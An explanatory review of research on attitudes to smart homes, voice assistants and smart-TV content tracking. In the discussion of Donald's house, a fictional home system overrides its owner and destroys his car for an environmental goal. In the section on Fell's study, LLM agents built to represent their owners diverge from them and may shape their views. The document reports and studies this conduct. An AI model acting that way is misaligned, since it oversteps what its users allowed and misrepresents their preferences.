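Pairing stories in this way is called contra-vision. The two stories, neither of which is a forecast, show the same technology in contrasting ways to try to draw out more varied reactions than either would alone. An ideal story might get only polite approval, and a disaster is easy to reject. The researchers also meant the stories to work as a breaching experiment by contradicting what people take for granted about how a home works. They had first planned to compare a fully automatic house with one that consults Donald, but noticed that their drafts were absurd and decided to use the absurdity.

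In an early draft of the car story, Donald, who thinks global warming is superstition, leaves for work and finds his car gone. He runs back inside for his phone to call the police. A voice from the speakers tells him that the car was producing too much carbon dioxide, so the system has sent it to a recycling company. The voice adds that there is a bicycle in the garage, which will also help with his cholesterol. In the final version, the replacement is an electric car.

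In the ideal version of this story, the system has the same sensors and can also act without asking. But there it only makes the air slightly damper, which Donald can easily put up with, whereas in the disastrous version his car is crushed and he cannot get it back. The disastrous system also acts to reduce his carbon footprint, which he never asked for, rather than for his health. Because the two versions differ in several ways, a preference for the ideal one would not show what people disliked about the other.

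In the discussion, Phil wanted to know who was recommending the change, and suspected a company of trying to "sell cars based on some dodgy grey statistics". Alan pointed out that people get attached to their cars. Sally compared the change to a scheme that forces the latest model on its customers, and said, "You would not like that kind of autonomy." An honest adviser might resolve Phil's objection but not Alan's, because an owner who was attached to the old car would still miss it.

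The groups saw the ideal scenarios first and were enthusiastic. They often dismissed the disastrous ones as technical faults that somebody would eventually fix, and found serious problems only when they imagined the technology in their own homes. The disastrous scenarios may therefore have contributed less than the method implies. Asking people to picture an ordinary evening at home with the ideal system might have produced many of the same objections.

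### What the groups expected of the house

Nilsson and colleagues found four expectations in the discussions. The first was that the house should be able to explain itself. Jill did not want to live in a house where she could not "account for things that were happening". But the groups did not ask for much technical detail. John said that everyone already lives in a house they don't understand, "unless you know what's going on in a gas boiler", and Harry replied that people do understand the thermostat. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people want to know what the system is doing, why and on whose behalf. They conclude that people want to know this before or while the system acts, whereas Donald hears about his car too late.

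Participants also expected the house to follow social norms. Rachel would not want the windows to open while she was out, however hot it was. Ben mentioned traffic noise as another problem with open windows, and Adam mentioned bees. Sue imagined five-year-olds alone in the house ordering chocolate and popcorn, and Jill thought the system should identify who would end up paying. To handle all these cases, the house would need more data about the family, including who was at home, what they were doing and what each of them was allowed to do. But the same groups were worried about how much data such a house would collect.

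Manufacturers have the same difficulty with norms. In *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 people who design, build or research smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and concluded that households may reject a system that works correctly if it violates their ideas of restraint, politeness or care. Some of the practitioners had learned to treat users' hesitation or long silences as a sign of discomfort, and one said that silence sometimes "says more than feedback forms".

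The third expectation was that the house would coordinate with the people in it. Matthew imagined coming home with 15 shopping bags and being asked whether he had bought carrots. "I would be angry!" he said. Sarah thought that spoken health advice would be embarrassing in front of visitors. She also pointed out that someone living on junk food to get through a run of 60-hour weeks would only feel worse if the house recommended salad. A system could detect the junk food quite easily, but it would need information about the person's job to determine that this was a bad time to mention it.

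*Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) describes reactions to robotic furniture meant to help people grow old at home. Participants welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full, but in many other situations they preferred to ask for it. Matthew's hands were also full, but his imaginary house asked him a question instead of taking a bag.

Finally, the groups expected to be able to control the house. Paul described a car that refuses to start when its driver has been drinking. This seems a good idea in general, but he wanted an off switch for emergencies, such as when somebody is bleeding to death and the driver has had a couple of beers. John asked what would happen if someone used the switch at 70 miles an hour, and Claire did not see why she should lose the automatic gearbox when she overruled one smart feature. She suggested a "sliding scale" of how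 smart the car should be. The caravan's visitors later asked for something similar.

The researchers had prompted some of these answers. In the disastrous stories, Donald was losing control of his spending and his windows seemed to open at random, so it is not surprising that people asked for control and explanations. When Sarah said that a house should never force anyone to live healthily, the researcher asked whether she preferred recommendations to a "totalitarian smart home", which was a leading question. Nilsson and colleagues reply that participants talked about many things the stories did not contain, and this is true of the bees, the five-year-olds and the bleeding passenger. The evidence is therefore strongest for social norms and for being able to overrule the system in an emergency.

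### Not understanding a system and not being able to stop it

A house could explain everything it does and still be impossible to control. In the draft of the car story, Donald knows why his car has gone because the voice has told him, but he can do nothing about it. He can presumably shut the windows, though he doesn't know why they open.

In several examples, participants distinguished between not understanding a system and not being able to control it. John was not troubled by a boiler he did not understand, presumably because he could turn it off. Rachel knew why the windows would open and still objected. The driver in Paul's example knows why the car will not start, so a clearer explanation would not help get anyone to hospital.

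The diaries and interviews about the Nest contain real cases of both. P16 had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked hot weather. The Nest then treated the lower temperature as the household's daily preference. P16 understood the mistake but could not get the Nest to make different assumptions, and said "I feel like I've lost control over it". P13 called the Nest "arrogant" because it did not keep to a temperature P13 had chosen for the night.

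P4 could control his Nest thermostat but did not understand it. He was working at home when the room became hot because the Nest had switched to its setting for an empty house. He turned that feature off but was not sure this would solve the problem, so for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour so that it would detect him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He regretted turning the feature off, but left it off because he expected it to go wrong again.

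An explanation might have saved P4 his walks, and P16 needed a way to tell the Nest that the visit was an exception. Yang and Newman suggest giving people small pieces of explanation while they use the thermostat for something else, and letting them mark a change that the system should not learn from.

The two problems can also make each other worse. P17 had the controls he needed but could not predict what they would do. After he deleted some temporary settings that the Nest had saved, it stopped learning altogether. He never found out why, and thought it was probably his own fault.

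*Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 owners of smart-home devices and interviewed eight of them. It found that breakdowns and uncertainty led owners to operate devices directly instead of relying on the automation. A wall switch lets someone turn off a lamp without knowing why it came on, but an adaptive film has no equivalent unless its makers also provide a standard version.

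### Automation for whom?

John gave the groups discussing Donald an example of a house doing something useful for the wrong reason. A washing machine breaks, and the house orders a spare part of a brand that wears out quickly, because this suits the machine's manufacturer. John might well have wanted a new part. Jack thought that Donald could accept a house that saved energy to reduce his bills, but might object if he heard that it saved energy for the environment.

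In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much people's sense of control over a household robot depends on who programs or operates it. They asked 21 people aged 18 to 34, recruited at an American university, to imagine using four such robots and to rate on a five-point scale how much in control they would feel. Two robots acted on their own, one running the manufacturer's program and the other learning from the user's demonstrations. The other two were operated remotely, one by the user and one by a professional the user did not know.

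Yang and colleagues' statistical model predicts ratings of 3.4 for the robot people steered themselves, 2.5 for the one they had taught and 1.5 for the one with the manufacturer's program. It predicts about 1.4 for the robot steered by a professional, although that robot did nothing on its own. The researchers conclude that involving a third party reduces people's sense of control more than autonomy does.

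The difference is smaller for robots that act on their own. Scores drop by 0.9 points when users teach a robot instead of steering it, and by another 1.0 when the manufacturer programs it instead. By this measure, people mind automation and outside control about equally. However, only the description of the user-taught robot mentioned a controller for taking over, so some of the second drop may come from having no obvious way to intervene.

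However, people do not always want to feel in control. Participants mostly preferred the two robots that act on their own for watering plants and fetching the post, but overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves when it was fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Choosing the music for a film is more like watering plants, so viewers might happily leave it to a system if they did not mind whose system it was.

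Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, also studied household energy, but let people try the AI. He interviewed 12 people in the UK and helped each one build an AI agent that would answer questions about energy as they would. Most liked the idea of an agent representing them. P7, who could not understand energy tariffs, would be "quite happy to let AI go ahead and find the best". But participants distrusted agents provided by energy suppliers, as Rodden's focus groups had more than a decade earlier.

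One participant, P14, opposed automated control of household appliances until he read his own agent's answer to the same question. He then realised that he objected to control by a third party, not to automation itself, and said "I'd rather manage my usage myself with smart controls". No other participant in these studies separated the two objections so clearly. However, P14 did so with the help of an AI, and Fell warns that agents may shape the opinions they are supposed to represent.

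Automation can be unwelcome even when it serves only its owner. P16's Nest cooled the house for a daughter who was no longer there because it guessed wrong, not to benefit anyone else. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), a study of robotic rooms, one participant did not want the room to predict their wishes, "because what if it predicts something wrong?" Another would accept the room watching them if it offered enough in return. Distrust of companies therefore explains only some of the resistance, since even a trustworthy company could sell a system that guesses badly.

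### Asking first

All 12 of Fell's participants initially wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission, much like the assistant that the caravan's visitors would have preferred. Some could imagine giving it more freedom once they trusted it. People who discussed the robotic furniture also wanted it to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They separately wanted it to tell them what it was about to do and why, though this alone would not let them refuse.

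Requiring permission protects people from a system's wrong guesses, but it leaves them with some of the work. If a thermostat needed approval for six temperature changes a day, its owner would have to respond more than 2,000 times a year. The owner would probably soon start agreeing without thinking, or turn the requests off. It seems better to let a system handle small matters alone once it has proved reliable, provided that people can tell whether it deserves their trust.

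Fell's results cast some doubt on that. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell compared how participants and their agents answered a new set of questions, some agents matched their owners closely and others mostly did not. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power is available, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The owners were thinking of times when they might need the car in a hurry, while the agents' answers were based on the benefits to the electricity grid. Participants could not have noticed this pattern, because each saw only their own agent. Like Donald's house, the agents put an environmental goal ahead of the owner's need for a car, but these owners had helped to design them.

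## Voice assistants: a listening presence in the room

A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo or Google Home, answers when people talk to it. Its microphones listen constantly for a wake word such as "Alexa". The speaker processes sound itself until it detects that word, then sends the command that follows to the maker's computers, where the voice assistant works out a reply. Some people who dislike these speakers object to the microphone, and others to having something in the room that talks.

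### "It feels like it occupies a room"

Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020), in *Strangers in the Room*, studied what makes people consider a household device "smart" and which of its features worry them. They first surveyed 120 UK owners online, 20 for each of six devices: light bulbs, speakers with voice assistants, security cameras, televisions, kitchen appliances and thermostats. From the answers they listed eight features, including voice control, an internet connection, learning from past behaviour and delegation (carrying out tasks on the user's behalf).

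They then interviewed 15 people for 30 to 45 minutes each. All had used smart devices, either their own or those of friends and family. The interviewees had a card for each device and each feature, and put the feature cards next to the devices they thought had those features. The interviewers asked what would concern them about each device, and whether it would help to move it to another room or remove a feature. Someone uneasy about the speaker could take away the card for voice control or the internet connection and say whether they still felt uneasy.

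The interviewees also discussed four fictional households. In one, parents used the devices to monitor their teenagers, and in another, every manufacturer tried to make as much money as possible from its device. The third was a home for vulnerable people, and the fourth was a rented home where a landlord or another tenant had installed all the devices. Seymour and colleagues took these scenarios from earlier papers on ethical concerns, so the scenarios were likely to prompt interviewees to raise problems such as spying and profiteering. None of the four involved a device that feels like somebody in the room, so the interviewees probably raised that idea themselves.

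P13 said that because people talk to Alexa, "it feels like it occupies a room", and objected to "the entity that speaks back to you" rather than to the microphone. P14 described the assistant as an "invisible person" in the room. P04 worried about being bossy to Alexa, which suggests that P04 also saw it as more than a microphone.

Seymour and colleagues distinguish between facts about where data go and how it feels to live with a device. Proof that a speaker sent nothing out of the house could reassure somebody who feared eavesdropping, but P13 might feel no different, because the speaker would still be in the room and still answer. Moving it into the hall might help P13, but would do little for somebody who makes private phone calls there. A mobile phone has a microphone too, but people who mostly use it by touch are unlikely to feel that it occupies a room.

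Only two of the quoted participants directly describe this sense of presence, and Seymour and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 shared it. More participants disliked devices that seemed too human in other ways. P01 said of a device that learned too much, "it's like it's got a mind of its own". The researchers relate such reactions to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel with things that are almost human. The talking AI in the caravan provoked similar remarks three years later. Seymour and colleagues think the discomfort may fade, noting that people once considered it frivolous to chat on the telephone.

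### Assuming more than one can see

The interviewees also feared what they did not know. "You don't know what else it's recording," said P07, who thought companies got far more marketing information than people realised. Seymour and colleagues found that users often had a good idea of what a speaker could record but knew little about what it did record. A speaker waiting for its wake word looks much the same as one secretly recording a whole conversation, so people can only guess which it is doing, and their guess depends largely on what they think of the company.

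P02 had seen advertisements that seemed to follow from a conversation near a voice assistant, and began to wonder how far manufacturers would go to make a profit. Coincidence could also explain the advertisements, since someone who sees a hundred of them a day and talks about dozens of subjects will occasionally see one that matches a conversation, and will not remember all those that did not.

When asked how to ease their privacy worries, interviewees often reached for the card representing the internet connection, then paused when they realised what the device would lose without it. "That's the smartness gone," said P11. As a compromise, P02 suggested that cameras could work like closed-circuit television and send pictures only within the home. That would address the fear of unseen recording if people believed it, although a speaker with the same restriction would still talk.

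### Where an answering machine was welcome

P01 had an autistic cousin who asked more questions than his mother could cope with. "If he's asking a machine, it will just keep answering his questions," P01 said. The device's replies, which made P13 uneasy, were the whole benefit for this boy.

P06 did not want voice control at the time but thought it might be welcome in 40 years, when everyday tasks could be harder. P02 described how a sensor, rather than a voice assistant, helped a friend whose mother had early-onset dementia. At 11 o'clock one night, it alerted the friend that her mother had gone to bed with the door open, and the friend could ask a neighbour to shut it.

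In two of these examples, however, someone else spoke for the person who would live with the device. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were quick to justify such devices for older people and gave little thought to what those people might object to. Similarly, the cousin might enjoy having a device that answers his questions patiently, or he might prefer to hear the answers from his mother.

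### Why some people bought a speaker and others refused

In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) compared 17 people who used a smart speaker with 17 who had considered owning one and decided against it. They recruited participants around their university in Michigan in summer 2017, without mentioning privacy in the advertisements. The users kept a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker and when they thought of using it but did not. The researchers then interviewed them at home, typically for about 45 minutes. They interviewed the non-users on campus, for somewhat less time.

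Most users had wanted convenience, such as checking the weather or playing music hands-free, which U15 found helpful when holding a baby. Eleven also saw themselves as early adopters. One of them had bought a speaker without really knowing what it was. Six said they would not have paid the full price.

Almost all the non-users could also see the convenience of a smart speaker. Nine thought it did too little to be worth having, and eight refused to have one because of privacy and security concerns. One non-user, NU05, said there was "no choice in the matter" with a phone, which could also listen, but that a smart speaker was something "I can avoid having". Participants in the caravan study made the same distinction between a phone and an adaptive television.

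The nearly even split between these two reasons cannot show which is more common, because the researchers left out people whose main reason was price and people who had never considered a speaker. National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019* (2019), a US survey, suggests how many people this might exclude. Of those who did not own a smart speaker, 60 per cent agreed that they did not need that type of technology in their lives, and only 20 per cent were interested in owning one. Interest was higher, at 31 per cent, among non-owners who already used voice commands on their phones, so familiarity with talking to machines may make people more interested.

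In Lau and colleagues' study, users and non-users understood smart speakers about equally well, and most people in both groups were unsure whether the speakers recorded everything. Users trusted them anyway, reasoning that storing every conversation would take too much space and that nobody would want to listen to people as uninteresting as themselves. Those who refused the speakers over privacy were more suspicious, and expected the company to change its terms or somebody to hack it.

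In 2019, news articles revealed that contractors were listening to recordings from voice assistants, first Amazon's and then others'. *Privacy concerns rise significantly* (2020) reports that the proportion of US adults who were moderately or very concerned about smart speakers and privacy rose from 46 per cent in January 2019, before these articles, to 53 per cent a year later. The news probably contributed to the rise, although the surveys alone cannot prove it.

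Some users were uneasy about the smart speakers they had bought. Eleven acknowledged that they had traded privacy for convenience or were willing to do so, five tried not to think about it, and one user, U08, had never connected smart speakers with privacy until the interview. Two had once taken great care to protect their data, and one of them said it "was just too much to fight".

The speakers' privacy controls did little to reassure users. Eleven knew about the button that mutes the microphone, but only two used it, and neither of them fully trusted it. One of the two, U15, used it mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Nine users said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker, and U09 explained, "I understand how electricity works." Users could also review and delete recordings of their commands, but only one had deleted any. Eleven looked through the recordings to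 see what they had said, often for amusement, and U15 checked what house sitters had asked.

None of the users seems to have felt an uncomfortable presence. Fifteen had put a speaker in one of the busiest parts of the home, and many moved it until it picked up their voices better. Six reported that it had responded when nobody was talking to it, and they found this funny. One possible reason is that people who would hate having a voice in the room don't buy a speaker. Another is that the interviewers asked about data and privacy controls, whereas Seymour and colleagues asked about anything that concerned people. Users also had few occasions to see the speakers as human, because many soon used them for little more than music and alarms.

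### Assistants that can hold a conversation

Both studies predate assistants built on large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text and can reply to almost anything. Older assistants matched each command to a limited set of requests. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) describe the change in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, a case study of their own work with older adults that draws on interviews and records of what people said to the devices in their homes.

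Before language models, the team had given Google Home speakers to 26 pairs, each an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and the person who helped care for them. One user told the speaker it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. It replied, "I don't know how to help with that." Seven pairs also tried spoken medication reminders. About 38 per cent of these interactions came from misunderstandings, as people rephrased their answers or asked the assistant why it thought they had not taken a pill.

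The team is now installing Amazon speakers with Robin, an assistant built on a language model, in apartments for older adults who live independently. Robin starts a conversation twice a day, at times the residents choose, and has information about their hobbies and the activities on offer. Some conversations last more than five minutes. But one resident, a former English teacher, saw Robin as enough of a conversation partner to be disappointed by its shallowness. She said that it discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a series of study guides that pupils often use instead of doing the reading.

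Zubatiy and colleagues saw it as a sign of success when people in the earlier homes treated the speaker as a being, while Seymour and colleagues linked the same habit to discomfort. Both teams may be right about the people they studied. An older person who wants company could welcome a presence that would annoy someone who wants only the weather forecast. Robin is still in an early trial, which cannot yet show whether residents will want to keep talking to it.

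*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) reports a questionnaire for older adults who had tried MeBo, a voice companion designed to help them record memories. Most liked its company, but some evidently did not want to keep using it. On a scale of one to five, the average scores were 4.24 for enjoyment and 4.12 for sociability. Intention to use MeBo averaged 3.92, the lowest score and the one participants disagreed about most. Seven people gave the maximum, but another seven chose the midpoint or lower.

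### What families and robot buyers imagine

Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, studied 13 pairs, each an American parent and their child aged 13 to 15. They interviewed each person separately for 20 minutes and let them try ChatGPT by text, voice and image. A week later, each pair spent a two-hour workshop imagining AI agents that could remember things and act on their own at home.

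The families wanted these agents to fill familiar roles: a household manager to deal with email and chores, a tutor to explain homework, and a family therapist with whom teenagers could discuss things they found hard to tell their parents. One mother pictured the AI as "that silent person in that conversation", who would step in when somebody sent her child an abusive message. P14 had been uneasy about an invisible person, whereas this mother wanted one as a chaperone, though it would be listening to her child's conversations rather than her own.

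One boy said that using ChatGPT "feels like I'm really talking to a friend". A 15-year-old girl thought her voice assistant sounded empathetic but rather robotic. She would have preferred it to have thoughts of its own instead of comforting her like a human, so more human-sounding speech might not please her.

Wen and colleagues conclude that teenagers trust AI agents more than parents do. They quote a 13-year-old boy who said "AI won't judge me" and a mother who found AI "creepy" and "invasive". But both had mixed feelings, depending on what the AI was for. The boy told his own mother that a talking buddy was "stupid", and the mother who was quoted wanted AI to translate between her generation and her child's. The study included only 13 parent-teenager pairs and did not count how many people held each opinion, so it is better evidence of these mixed feelings than of a gap between generations.

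A father in the workshops thought that what a therapist agent learned should not automatically reach a tutor agent, even if the same system ran both. Families can expect a human therapist to keep a secret from a human tutor, but two agents with different names and voices may share one memory. The families had never lived with the agents they described.

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 Americans about a household robot that could talk, recognise people and move around. All of them had owned a smart-home device and used an AI chatbot. The robot did not exist, but the researchers pretended that a company wanted opinions on it. Unlike the caravan team, they revealed this afterwards and let participants withdraw their answers, which nobody did. Most participants explained social robots by comparing them with something like Alexa or ChatGPT. Participants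 struggled to identify the risks of something so new, and many were interested in having one despite their concerns.

These participants also expected the US health privacy law to cover a robot used for medical purposes, which it did not. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of people who used general chatbots for their mental health, suggests a reason for such mistakes. When a chatbot talks like a therapist, people may assume that the rules protecting what they tell a therapist also apply to the chatbot. P07 had assumed that a speaker collected more than anyone could see, whereas people using a sympathetic chatbot may make the opposite mistake and assume they have more protection than they do.

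### As the data travel further

A survey makes it easier to measure how much people care where their data go. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, surveyed 412 people in China about home voice assistants and interviewed 40 of them. Participants rated the privacy risk of various kinds of data from one to seven, given how far the data travelled and who received them. The results do not separate assistants built on language models from older ones.

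| Where the data go | Average perceived risk (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Stay on the device | 4.59 |
| Travel within the home | 4.55 |
| Travel over the internet | 4.89 |
| Reach the assistant's provider | 4.66 |
| Reach other companies | 4.85 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a surge in perceived risk when data leave the home or pass from the provider to other companies. The increases are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, at about a third and a fifth of a point. Ratings for data that never leave the device are more surprising because they are already above the middle of the scale. Participants may have doubted that the data would stay on the device, or worried about other people in the home.

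The interviewees expressed the difference more strongly. P23 compared sharing data with other companies to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house". P35 said it was like the assistant gossiping with advertisers, which likens the leak to a betrayal by someone the household knows. Such a leak might feel worse if the assistant seems more like a person, though the survey did not test this.

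Encryption lowered the perceived risk of sending data over the internet to about the level for data within the home. Removing names and other identifying details helped less when the data went to other companies, partly because participants did not trust those companies to do it properly.

More information did not necessarily reassure people. Participants rated data as riskier when they were more aware that assistants collected it. One participant (P5) felt more vulnerable after realising that a record of when smart lights were on could reveal someone's sleeping habits.

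### Easier to relate to, or more unsettling?

More fluent conversation seems to make assistants easier to relate to, at least for people who want to talk to them. Older smart speakers failed so often that conversation was hardly possible, whereas Robin's users talk to it for minutes at a time and a teenager can compare ChatGPT to a friend. But greater fluency doesn't resolve P13's complaint about an entity that speaks back. It could strengthen the sense of presence, particularly if the assistant speaks first, as Robin does.

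People probably experience a fluent voice assistant as company or intrusion depending on whether they invited it and what they want it for. Robin's users choose when it speaks, and P01's cousin would be the one asking the questions. A flatmate or guest who had no say might feel differently about the same voice. Fluency also does little to reduce distrust of the company behind the assistant, and it could make that distrust more justified if people confide in the assistant because it sounds kind.

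The evidence for all this is indirect. None of these studies asked the same people about an older assistant and a newer one in their own homes, and Zubatiy and colleagues' earlier participants had cognitive impairments that Robin's users may not share. None of the studies of newer assistants measured the sense of presence that P13 described. Researchers could measure it by randomly choosing some households with an old smart speaker to receive a version built on a language model, while the others kept their old one. After several months, they could ask everyone in each home, including those who had not wanted a speaker, whether it felt as though somebody else was in the room.

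## Owners of smart TVs: discomfort without a way out

Only a few of the people interviewed outside the caravan owned a smart television, so most had to guess what a company might learn from one. *Watching the Watchers*, a Northeastern University study (Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues, 2027; online 2026), reports that 82 per cent of American households now have a set that can identify and report what is on its screen. These televisions don't change the programme, but they already collect the kind of viewing data that adaptive media would use.

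### From the screen to the advertisement

Automatic content recognition (ACR) is the software in a smart TV that identifies whatever is on the screen and reports it to the maker or its partners. It works much like Shazam, the app that names a song after hearing a few seconds of it. Suppose a family watches a cookery contest through an aerial:

1. The television takes samples of the picture, the sound or both. LG's documentation gives an interval of 10 milliseconds between samples, and Samsung's gives half a second.
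2. Software turns the samples into a fingerprint, a short code that represents that moment of the programme.
3. The television sends its fingerprints to a server, which looks for them in a library of films, advertisements and live channels. A match shows that this set had the cookery contest on at ten past eight.
4. The company adds the match to its record of what the set has shown, and places the household in an audience segment, such as people who like cooking.
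5. A firm that sells saucepans pays to show its advertisement to that segment.

ACR recognises programmes, not the people watching them, so it cannot detect whether the father or the daughter chose the contest, or whether they had both gone to bed and left it on. But a long record of what a household watches can identify the household, even when the picture is first turned into a code.

### What Samsung and LG sets sent in 2024

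Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, tested a Samsung and an LG television in Britain and in California. They connected each set to the internet through a computer that recorded its traffic, then left it running for an hour at a time in various uses. The traffic was encrypted, so they could see how much data went to each address but not what the data contained. These are the British results for the LG set with ACR on:

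| What the LG set was showing | Kilobytes exchanged with the ACR server |
|---|---|
| A broadcast channel, through an aerial | 4,760 |
| A laptop or games console, through an HDMI cable | 4,297 |
| A phone or laptop screen, sent over Wi-Fi | 266 |
| Its own home page | 265 |
| Netflix or YouTube | 264 |
| LG's free streaming channels | 263 |

Watching Netflix produced no more traffic than leaving the set idle on its home page, so the set was probably not sending fingerprints of what people watched there. Anselmi and colleagues suggest copyright and Netflix's wish to keep control of its own audience figures as reasons. The Samsung set followed a similar pattern. In California, both makers' own streaming channels produced about as much traffic as a broadcast channel.

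The HDMI result matters most to people who distrust smart TVs, because ACR would still operate even if they ignored all the smart features and used the set only as a screen for a laptop.

The researchers had to change 11 settings on the LG television and six on the Samsung to opt out of all advertising and tracking. Traffic to the ACR addresses then stopped in both countries. On each television, a single setting for "viewing information" controls ACR itself. Logging out of the owner's account made no difference, which suggests that the companies recognise the television rather than the person who signed in.

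### "What's the point of fighting it?"

For *Understanding User Privacy Concerns of Shared Smart TVs*, a University of Chicago study released in October 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues held in-depth interviews with 22 users. Participants were unsure what their televisions collected and wanted clearer information about it. They were uncomfortable with how the sets handled their personal information, but felt forced to accept it because they could not opt out. One of the caravan's visitors had called such an arrangement a covenant, but these owners seem never to have had a chance to negotiate.

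The same participants worried far less about sharing a television with acquaintances in private than about using one in a hotel or an Airbnb. At home, people usually know who else uses the set. A hotel guest who signs in to a streaming service may leave the account open for the next guest, and doesn't know how the owner or the last guest changed the settings. ACR probably reveals less about a hotel guest than about a family at home, because the data from one hotel television combines the viewing of hundreds of strangers. The worry in hotels therefore seems to be about other people at least as much as the manufacturer.

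Consumer Reports' undated *We Asked TV Owners to Find Their Privacy Settings. Here's What Happened* helps explain why owners see no way out. An interface design specialist interviewed 16 American volunteers online as they clicked through screenshots from the kind of television they had at home, trying to find the privacy policy and the settings that reduce data collection.

None of the 16 owners had read a whole user agreement when setting up their television. Vincent, who owned an LG, said he had probably "just said okay to most everything", because people want to play with a new toy right away. Samsung's policy was more than 8,000 words long and would take over half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Roku's was about half as long, at 4,200 words, but Maureen thought it was "designed to confuse and bore the consumer". Roku replied that the length reflected how thorough the policy was.

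Not all the volunteers minded the data collection. Gary saved his attention for bank documents and didn't read the small print for "everyday consumer objects". Olga found it irritating that companies "build a profile on what kind of consumer you are" and then use it to target advertisements. But whether or not it bothered them, they did not think they could do much about it, and one asked, "So what's the point of fighting it?" None had realised they could control any of the data collection, and they had trouble finding the settings even when the interviewer asked them to look.

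Philip believed, correctly, that if he refused the privacy policy, he would lose the streaming services he had bought the television for. Owners of LG and Samsung sets could decline the user agreement but then could not stream anything. Amazon, Roku and Android televisions required acceptance, and an Android set would not work without it, even as an ordinary offline television.

However, accepting the policy and allowing ACR are separate decisions, and most sets let owners turn ACR off later without giving up streaming. The volunteers seem to have thought that accepting the policy settled both. Someone who has just learned that "Accept" is the only button that works has little reason to search the menus for a way to turn ACR off.

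### Does opting out still work?

Owners who doubted in 2024 that opting out of ACR worked would have been wrong about the sets that Anselmi and colleagues tested, but the Northeastern study, *Watching the Watchers*, gives their doubts more support. It covers 12 televisions from ten manufacturers, and their eight operating systems run about 95 per cent of American smart TVs. The researchers ran 5,943 automated experiments, testing every use of each set with ACR on and again after opting out.

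*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), a digest of reports in The Verge, describes the results. Most of the televisions stopped sending data to the suspected ACR addresses after the researchers opted out, but sets from Samsung, Roku and Vizio did not stop altogether:

- **Samsung:** traffic fell but continued when the set showed broadcast channels, Samsung's own streaming service or a device on an HDMI cable. Samsung told The Verge that a set stops collecting viewing data as soon as its owner opts out, and that the company deletes what it already holds.
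- **Roku:** on a Roku set and a TCL set that runs Roku's software, ACR still applied to Roku's own channel. The TCL menus disclose this and the Roku menus do not.
- **Vizio:** opting out made no difference to the traffic. The company denied that this was ACR data and described it as routine information about diagnostics and performance.

The researchers could not settle the matter because nearly all the traffic was encrypted. Vizio's explanation is possible, since televisions do need to report faults, but their owners cannot check it either.

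Samsung's result differs from the one in 2024, perhaps because the two teams tested different models at different times. Their methods also differed. Anselmi and colleagues counted only internet addresses with "acr" in their names, and warned that this might not work for every manufacturer. The Northeastern team played chosen material on the TVs and looked for servers whose traffic changed in response, so it could have found addresses that the earlier audit missed.

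### Where owners' distrust is accurate

Olga is right about profiles and targeted advertisements. Samsung and LG sort viewers into segments and sell advertising on that basis. The uncertainty Wang and colleagues found among owners is also reasonable, because even researchers who have recorded thousands of sessions still cannot say exactly what some televisions send.

Owners who believe nothing can be done, and so never look for the opt-out setting, usually miss one that works. Nine of the 12 sets in the Northeastern test came from makers other than Samsung, Roku and Vizio, and among those nine, opting out had a known exception only on the TCL set with Roku's software. A Vizio owner may be right to be suspicious, but could get more certainty by disconnecting the set from the internet than by changing its settings.

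People can also overestimate ACR. Consumer Reports told its readers that manufacturers can use the technology to see what they watch even on a streaming service, but both technical studies found almost no sign of this for Netflix and YouTube. Netflix and YouTube do keep their own records of what their customers watch.

ACR also does not involve listening to viewers. LG told The Verge that its version makes fingerprints from the television's own sound and captures no images. Voice control is a separate feature with its own microphone, and neither study set out to test it. In Portugal, the technology publication TEK Notícias raised questions about audio that LG sets stored while offline. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reported in November 2026 that the consumer group Citizens Voice wants the courts to investigate. LG denies an accusation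 that it created 216,000 "spy TVs".

On other points, owners seem to suspect too little. None of the volunteers quoted by Consumer Reports mentioned that a television might identify content from a laptop or games console. They were also thinking about deliberate data collection by companies, whereas the Northeastern researchers found a leak. A flaw in Vidaa, the operating system on sets from Hisense, Toshiba and other brands, let the researchers receive other people's ACR results. In three hours they collected data from more than a million televisions, each with a permanent identifier that its owner could not reset. Vidaa confirmed the flaw and added a login requirement, but the messages were still unencrypted on 4 November 2026.

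One visitor to the Living Room had warned that even a company with good intentions can be hacked.

### The Texas cases

According to the law firm Willkie (2025), Texas sued Hisense, Sony, Samsung, LG and TCL on 15 December 2025 for recording what people watched without their knowledge or consent and selling the information for advertising. The state relied on its law against deceptive trade practices, so the case was about whether the companies had misled their customers, not whether ACR should exist.

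According to State AG Report's *Texas AG Strikes Samsung Deal over Smart TV Data Collection*, Texas alleged that Samsung's unclear set-up screens steered people into turning ACR on, and that the company scattered the settings for turning it off across several menus. Vincent's hurried evening with his new LG fits the first part of this description, and the volunteers' search for their settings fits the second.

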